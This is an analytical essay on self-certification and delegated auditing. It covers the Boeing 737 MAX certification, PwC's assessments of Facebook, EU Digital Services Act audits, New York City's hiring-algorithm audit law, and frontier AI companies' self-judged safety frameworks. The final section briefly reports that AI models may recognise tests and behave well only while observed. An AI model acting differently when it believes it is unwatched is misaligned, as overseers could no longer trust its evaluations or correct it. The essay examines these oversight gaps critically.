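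On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

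The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive on handling a runaway stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

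Other things went wrong besides certification. A Florida company had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the company's repair certificate. But because any sensor can fail, a safe design should tolerate losing one.

### Why the certification failed

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise about 1,500 representatives. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing model, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this shortage may have left too few specialists on the MAX. The shortage could also explain why the FAA delegated documents it had meant to keep, but not why Boeing's submissions described MCAS so poorly. Extra engineers would still have needed better information.

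The evidence of commercial pressure inside Boeing is more direct. The company was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It avoided emphasising MCAS as new because, according to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, doing so might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

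Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In the leniency model, V for these employees is a career at Boeing, which may be worth far more than one client's fees. The survey measured perceptions and does not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. However, the FAA's interviews with representatives had also led to a formal finding about undue pressure.

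The committee went further and blamed "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". Its best evidence is that FAA managers twice overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, over the MAX's rudder cables and over the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA staff survey completed in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation responded, however, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, although much of it relies on Boeing's and the FAA's own records.

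The officials who approved the removal of MCAS from the manual depended on Boeing for the facts and did not know how powerful the system had become. Their position is better described as information capture, since none of this evidence shows that captured managers knowingly approved a system they understood to be that powerful.

Capture more plausibly explains the growth of delegation. In 2012 an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme co-chaired a committee on certification reform, and the FAA used its recommendations to expand delegation. Three unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that later audits were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. But Congress had told the FAA to work with industry on certification, so the agency was partly following elected politicians. This makes Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to meet, because it requires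 proof that industry caused the shift and that the shift harmed the public.

Penalties gave Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 it settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion.

### The case for delegation

A regulator that refused to delegate would need to compete with the companies it regulates to hire thousands of specialists, and then keep their knowledge current, whereas manufacturers' engineers already know the product. According to FAA data, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Most aviation authorities delegate too, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged.

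Defenders can also point to the accident record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death.

This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the company-run programme, which the FAA fully implemented only in 2009, when most of the aircraft then in service had already been certified. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduce accidents. Because crashes are rare, certification can deteriorate for years before it shows in the accident rate.

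The staffing argument also applies to frontier AI, where government institutes are small and companies judge their own models. Brundage and colleagues propose private outside auditors partly so that governments do not have to supply all the expertise. Aviation's experience suggests that whoever does the checking needs to be able to communicate directly with the regulator.

### The 2020 reforms and the door-plug failure

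Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, which covers MCAS. The FAA must approve each authorised representative, and managers may not interfere with their work. Before delegating decisions on a novel critical feature, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

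The FAA also asked outside specialists to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, which now compares readings from both sensors. Its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing.

Boeing still pays the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management and made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay and furlough decisions.

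On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had opened the plug during a repair and left out the four bolts that secured it. The board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence of whether the 2020 law had improved the certification of designs. After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

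The FAA has treated Boeing's authority over designs separately from its authority to declare each finished aircraft fit to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In June 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue the certificates for both aircraft again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

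Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with its authorised representatives. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, although the representative believed the aircraft did not meet the standards.

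## Audits of large online platforms: Facebook's privacy assessments and the EU Digital Services Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy practices, whereas Boeing's certifiers were its own employees. But Facebook's managers wrote the criteria that the firm applied. In April 2017 the firm reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working. By then, Facebook staff had known for 16 months that a researcher had passed personality profiles of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The European Union has since required yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Its rules are tighter, but the platforms still choose and pay their auditors.

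### How PwC assessed Facebook

The FTC's order took effect in August 2012 and settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. It required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to obtain an outside assessment of it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments. According to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

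The assessor had to follow procedures and standards generally accepted in its profession. This allowed several kinds of review, and Facebook used an attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a statement by the company's management.

1. Facebook's managers described the privacy programme in a written statement. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions supported by 61 controls.
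2. PwC interviewed staff, observed procedures and inspected documents to see whether the controls were operating.
3. PwC gave an opinion on whether the controls protected users' information. PwC's report for 2015 to 2017, released in redacted form in 2018, measured them against "Company-specific criteria".
4. Facebook sent the report to the FTC.

PwC therefore did more than accept Facebook's statements. It relied on Facebook mainly for the list of things to test, so it could miss a risk that managers left off the list, however carefully it worked.

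Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argues that assessments under FTC orders can be circular, because management says its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies this based on management's statement. In an example she quotes from a security expert, a lenient assessor confirms that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a stricter one tries to set up an account with a weak password. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* reports that PwC appeared to concede that companies could in effect set the terms of their own evaluation.

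Gray also found that Facebook's criteria did not resemble the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles, and that the assessments did not appear to trace where users' data went. She worked from heavily redacted reports, so the hidden passages may have contained some of what she found missing.

FTC officials had led the public to expect something tougher. One of them, James Kohm, said an audit might take six months and that the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". But the order did not define "assessment" well, which would have made it harder for the FTC to reject an attestation.

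The FTC did read the reports and ask questions. In 2015 it wanted PwC to verify how the assessment had covered companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", for Facebook to forward to the FTC, though it offered to speak to FTC staff directly. In June 2017 the FTC again asked about acquired companies. Judging by the replies, neither inquiry concerned the outside apps that collected users' data with Facebook's permission.

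### The Cambridge Analytica transfer

One of those apps belonged to a researcher in the United Kingdom. The SEC's *Complaint* (2019) against Facebook gives the dates in the table, except those of PwC's assessment. Facebook settled the case, so no court tested the allegations.

| Date | The data transfer | PwC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Facebook stops new apps from collecting data about users' friends, but lets existing apps continue for a year | Previous two-year period |
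| Summer and autumn 2014 | About 270,000 users take a personality survey through the researcher's app, which also collects data on tens of millions of their friends | Previous two-year period |
| February 2015 | The transfer to Cambridge Analytica is under way | New period begins |
| May 2015 | The researcher finishes passing on data about some 30 million American users | |
| December 2015 | *The Guardian* reports the story; the researcher and Cambridge Analytica confirm to Facebook that he transferred personality scores; Facebook tells them to delete the data | |
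| June 2016 | The researcher admits that he also passed on names, birthdays, locations and "likes" | |
| February 2017 | | Period ends |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies that it has deleted the data | PwC reports that the controls were effective |
| March 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges the violation | |

Estimates of how many people were affected vary because sources count different groups. The FTC alleged that the app had collected data from 50 to 65 million friends, while the privacy group EPIC cites a later estimate of 87 million users.

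More than 30 Facebook employees knew about the transfer, including senior managers in the legal, policy and privacy groups. Nobody outside the two companies seems to know whether any of them told PwC, a gap that MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* pointed out when the report became public. Either PwC's tests failed to uncover the transfer, or PwC was told about it and considered it compatible with effective controls.

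Either way, the assessment probably went wrong at the first step, when Facebook's managers decided what PwC would measure. If one criterion had been that Facebook checks whether developers who misuse data have really deleted it, PwC would have had reason to pull the files on known violations, including this prominent one. It would have found that the researcher's first account was incomplete and that Facebook's evidence of deletion was only written assurances from the people who had broken its rules.

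PwC has a partial defence. It promised reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and the app had gathered most of the data before the assessment period began. Facebook also closed the loophole for older apps in April 2015. But the discovery, the incomplete answers and the researcher's later admission all fell within the period. In 2019 the FTC alleged that the privacy programme PwC had found effective was not reasonably designed to address privacy risks.

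### What the FTC changed in 2019

Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook still selects its assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must both approve the choice. Facebook can remove an assessor only if a majority of the committee agrees. In the leniency model, this lowers r, the chance that the auditor loses the client after an adverse report. The assessor also meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present.

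The assessor may no longer base any finding primarily on statements by Facebook's management. It must identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind its conclusions, explain why they are sufficient, and report any gaps in the programme. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. The assessor cannot withhold its documents from the FTC on grounds of confidentiality, which should make a lenient report easier to expose.

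The new rule on incidents is the most relevant to the Cambridge Analytica case. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the misuse to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. If this rule had applied in December 2015, PwC and the FTC would have heard about the transfer by about mid-January 2016.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, reported that Protiviti found significant gaps but judged the overall framework appropriately comprehensive. Its report was more critical than PwC's, although Facebook had selected both assessors. The new rules may not fully explain the difference, because Facebook had changed its assessor and rebuilt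 its privacy programme at the same time, and a programme only months old may have more gaps.

### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms regularly publish reports on the content they remove and the complaints they receive. Critics have long regarded these reports as public relations. Zornetta (2026) describes the audits required by Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as an attempt to make such disclosures verifiable. The DSA became law in 2022, and its audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search.

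Each of these services must arrange and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers most of the DSA's duties, including handling complaints, labelling advertisements and protecting minors. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and then to reduce them.

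The law restricts who can audit a platform. An audit firm must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat. The fee cannot depend on the result. Within these limits, the platform picks its own auditor. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* criticises this choice, since the law could have had an independent body identify competent auditors.

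On paper, the platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and refrain from obstructing or unduly influencing their work. This should allow an auditor to inspect how a recommendation system behaves as well as what the company has written about it.

The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty and on the service as a whole:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
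- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion may issue a disclaimer explaining why. After any opinion that is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, because only the European Commission can decide that one of these platforms has broken its special duties under the law.

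### What the first two rounds found

The first audit reports appeared at the end of 2024 and the second set about a year later. *From regulation to reality* counts the overall opinions in the first round, and *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts those in the second. Both articles appeared in Compact, a Dutch magazine published by the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) breaks down the opinions behind those totals.

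| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 21 (Temu and XNXX had not yet published) |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive or positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 2 (Stripchat and Snapchat) |
| Positive share of the separate opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

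Auditors were satisfied with most of what they checked, but nearly every service failed overall because a negative opinion on any single duty makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor gives 40 opinions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one negative is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. The overall result is therefore a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, since a platform with one minor failure gets the same result as one with twenty serious failures.

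KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* finds that content moderation received the most negative opinions in the second round. Many of the duties in this area are fairly concrete. For example, an auditor can sample removed posts and count how many users received a proper explanation.

Auditors were easier to satisfy on systemic risk. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that most first-round opinions under Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments, and that X, formerly Twitter, was the only provider to receive any negative ones. Auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risk, linked each risk to a remedy, and kept their paperwork in line with the law. A platform could pass this check even if its remedies did little. To test the remedies, auditors would need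 methods for studying complex algorithms, which they have not yet developed. The technical depth of the audits also varied widely between platforms.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms had also defined some of the compliance benchmarks disclosed in the audit reports. The DSA sets the underlying duty, so a platform has less freedom than Facebook had in writing its nine assertions. But a duty to reduce risk "effectively" needs a good deal of interpretation, and a platform that interprets it has some influence over the audit's result. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders challenge them, whereas the public saw Facebook's criteria only in redacted form.

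### Auditors' opinions beside the Commission's findings

The Commission investigates platforms itself, so its findings could serve as a partial check on the auditors. If the Commission and an auditor examined the same duty on the same platform and reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence that the audits work.

The auditor and the Commission appear to agree that there was cause for concern about systemic risk at X. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered how X assessed and reduced the risks from illegal content. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) followed in August 2024, in the round that produced the negative opinions. Because the auditor knew that the Commission had already named X's handling of these risks as a likely problem, its opinion is weaker evidence than an independent finding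 would have been. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. That decision did not settle whether X had handled its systemic risks properly, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the auditor's negative opinions on them.

The case of AliExpress, an online marketplace, is less encouraging. In June 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, partly because it did not consistently penalise traders who repeatedly broke its rules. DSA Observatory reports that first-round auditors had issued four disclaimers, meaning they gave no opinion, on systemic risk for providers the Commission was actively investigating. Besides X, the audited services under investigation at the time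 were AliExpress, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, so these were probably the four. If so, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion on the duty that the Commission considered breached.

Auditors may have had honest reasons to hold back, since the Commission interprets the law with more authority than they do and may have evidence they lack. Unfortunately, a DSA auditor who expects a verdict from the Commission can decline to give an opinion, whereas auditors in Gujarat had to submit a reading even if they expected a back-check. When DSA auditors decline, the Commission's verdict can't be used to test their work, and readers get few independent opinions on the platforms that worry the regulator most.

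### Whether platforms have captured their auditors

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the DSA was still a proposal, that platforms could capture their independent auditors. The concern is plausible because the clients are so large. In the first round, Google ran five of the 19 audited services and Meta ran two. An audit firm that lost Google would lose access to more than a quarter of the market, which makes V, the value of a client's future fees, very large. The final law added the limits on related services and long relationships with clients, but neither stops a platform from replacing an auditor after one harsh report.

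AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, classes the DSA audits as second-party assessments because the auditors work under contract to the platforms. It warns of "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a platform look accountable. It would also like the rules to support adversarial auditors, who study platforms without a contract. AlgorithmWatch does such audits itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its description of the contracts is accurate.

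Auditors gave 18 of 19 services a negative overall opinion, which obliged the platforms to respond in public. Auditors controlled by their clients would be very unlikely to do this, so the audit rounds do not support a simple account of capture. The results are more consistent with milder leniency, in which auditors report clear failures on concrete duties but accept paperwork as evidence of compliance with vague and commercially sensitive ones. Even this pattern has an innocent explanation, because there is still no agreed way to measure whether a platform has reduced a risk to elections or to children's mental health.

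The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is also hard to interpret. Platforms had a year to act on the auditors' recommendations, and KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement. KPMG is an accounting firm in the market for these audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The fall could also have happened because auditors learned what their clients would tolerate. An outside team could distinguish between the two explanations by re-examining a random sample of the positive opinions, with the same access to data and premises that the auditors had.

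## A required audit that few published: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but it has no list of the employers that must do so. The European Commission names the platforms that owe a yearly audit, so anyone can see which reports are missing. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 students searched for the New York audits at 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. Nobody could tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law or had no duty to publish one.

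### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers some of the software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and candidates for promotion. Enforcement began in July 2023. Before an employer uses a covered tool, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

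The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor that supplies it, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

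impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 150 women and selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for an interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

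Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could keep using it under that law, provided that the employer published the figure. The law relies on publicity to let applicants avoid biased tools and to give employers and vendors a reason to adopt fairer ones.

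The ratio can also mislead. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, men could get almost every interview even if men and women scored above the median equally often. In small groups, one person can change the ratio sharply. In one of the city's worked examples, three of four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, as did two of four Pacific Islander women. That difference of one person lowers the ratio from 1.00 to 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that this exception removed 20% of the impact ratios from published audits, mostly those for indigenous groups.

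### The search for audits

The students, all at Cornell University, looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
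| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by email or mail and the students did not apply for any jobs. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional work.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not apply to it. They list seven possible reasons for not finding an audit, which have different legal consequences.

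| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It had the tool audited and kept the results private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
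| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the rules require clear and conspicuous posting |

This makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, and the 18 that published audits were among them, 90% complied. If 200 did, only 9% complied. Surveys suggest that AI hiring tools are common but don't show how many meet the law's definition.

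The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

### How employers put themselves outside the law

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

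Two employers can use the same software and only one of them owe an audit. If the first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, the law covers it. If the second gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, and never lets the score overrule the other factors, it owes no audit, although the software may be just as biased. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. No official has to approve that decision, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

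For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. In public comments in January 2023, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves, while industry wanted to keep it. The test stayed, but the agency drafting the rules could only interpret the phrase, not delete it, because the city council had written it into the law in 2021. The agency also widened another part of the definition, which sets out what techniques count as AI. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the evidence of what the industry wanted is good, but the evidence that its lobbying determined the wording is weaker.

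Some employers that accept the law covers them may still prefer not to publish an audit. Fines for a year of daily violations would total at most $547,500, so if the chance of being fined is 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a federal or private discrimination case, which could cost far more.

The published results fit this explanation. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit containing two ratios below 0.8, though the researchers don't know why. Alternatively, employers with fairer tools may be more willing to have them audited. In either case, the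 published audits are a poor guide to the tools in use.

### Auditors' experience of the law

The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data auditors need. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing it over, and one called the vendor the only adversary in the process. Auditors also said that confidentiality agreements made the data harder to get.

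Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they use the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude data from certain periods if the published summary discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

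Missing data on race and sex is a more basic problem. Auditors said some of their colleagues guessed these from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed half of its applicants were women, because half of the population is. Assuming an even split among both applicants and selected candidates produces an impact ratio of 1.0 whatever the tool does. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the difficulties their auditing firm met.

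The rules on independence did not settle who could act as an auditor. Some employers had their early audits done in-house, arguing that a different department counted as independent, although the rules exclude their own employees. Many auditors already had a relationship with the client, and some earned more from advising companies than from auditing them. In the leniency model, that advisory work raises V, the value of a client's future fees. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, New York's rules do not explicitly ban auditors from selling advisory services to the companies they audit.

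### The Comptroller's check on the regulator

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

DCWP examined 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential violations involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They add that all 32 companies had already published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties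 Union had collected. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that DCWP read published audits too leniently, but it doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and very few complaints came in. One IT supplier's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number at two in two years. Part of the reason may be that 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints, didn't pass complaints on. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

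A better phone line would solve only part of the problem. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about employers that used a tool without the required audit, summary or notice. But applicants must first know that the employer used a tool, and they learn this mainly from the notice. An employer that ignores the whole law is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that sends notices but skips the audit.

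Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more without complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. DCWP could clearly read companies' websites without a complaint, since it did so for the 32, but it is less clear whether it could demand an employer's internal hiring records. DCWP also made little use of the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

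In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints about tools applicants can't see would have little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of technical experts, and monitoring of the yearly audit requirement. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found.

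In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations. In Local Law 25 of 2026, the city council ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

Two states have taken a different approach from New York City's. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from the city's but requires detailed notices instead of audits. It applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there, like those in New York City, will have to judge how much their tools influence decisions.

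### Self-exemption in frontier AI

Null compliance arose in New York because the law could apply to thousands of employers, and whether it covered each one depended on private facts about how that employer hired. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a regulator could name them all, and it would be obvious if one failed to publish a required audit.

Even when outsiders know who the developers are, they may not know which models need an audit. Suppose a law required audits only of models that could "substantially assist" a biological attack, and let each developer decide which of its models qualified. A developer that published no audit might have only harmless models, or it might have misjudged a dangerous one. The same doubt could arise over a model that the company uses only internally, or an update that it does not count as a new model. New York employers that decide they are exempt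 don't have to file anything, and European law also lets some AI providers exempt themselves. One remedy would be to make developers give a regulator written reasons for every exemption, and to let the regulator test the model.

Relying on complaints would probably work even worse for frontier AI. A job applicant knows that an employer rejected them, but the public may never learn that a model used only inside a company exists. Complaints would have to come mainly from employees, who risk their careers by making them.

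Another difficulty in New York, getting information from separate vendors that have no duty under the law, would matter less for frontier AI because developers hold their own models and test results. The New York case can't show whether publishing audits makes AI systems safer or fairer, because so few employers published them and nobody knows how the tools without published audits performed.

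## Safety frameworks that AI companies write and judge themselves

Frontier AI companies write their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company defines what would make a model dangerous, tests its own models and decides what to do about the results. This gives AI companies even more freedom than employers in New York City, who can avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law does not cover their hiring software. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the companies still choose most of what it contains.

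### How a safety framework works

Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The company's safety framework might handle this danger in five steps.

| Step | Invented example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set a capability threshold | "The model can attack a well-defended network without expert help" | The company |
| Test the model | The model attempts 200 hacking exercises | The company chooses the tests, and may ask outsiders to run some |
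| Decide whether it has crossed the threshold | The model completes 120 exercises, and staff debate whether that amounts to attacking a well-defended network | The company's experts and managers |
| Apply the safeguards that the threshold triggers | Filters block hacking requests, and staff monitor how people use the model | The company chooses the safeguards and judges whether they work |
| Sign off | Senior managers release the model, restrict it or hold it back | The company's leaders |

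The company can also rewrite the rule behind any of these steps.

A test score rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, has said that it has no definitive way to measure "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to work independently for long periods, and that it relies on tests it believes are reasonable proxies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The tests may also be getting less reliable. A model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends, and OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers are losing the ability to study how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

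Boeing had similar discretion when it rated a failure of MCAS as "major" instead of "catastrophic", but the FAA still had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it. California does not require anyone outside the company to approve a frontier model.

Developers commission outsiders mostly to test particular capabilities and safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies comply with their frameworks. An outside tester can therefore report a worrying score accurately and have no say in whether the company acts on it.

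### Anthropic's dropped pledge and OpenAI's restrictions

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

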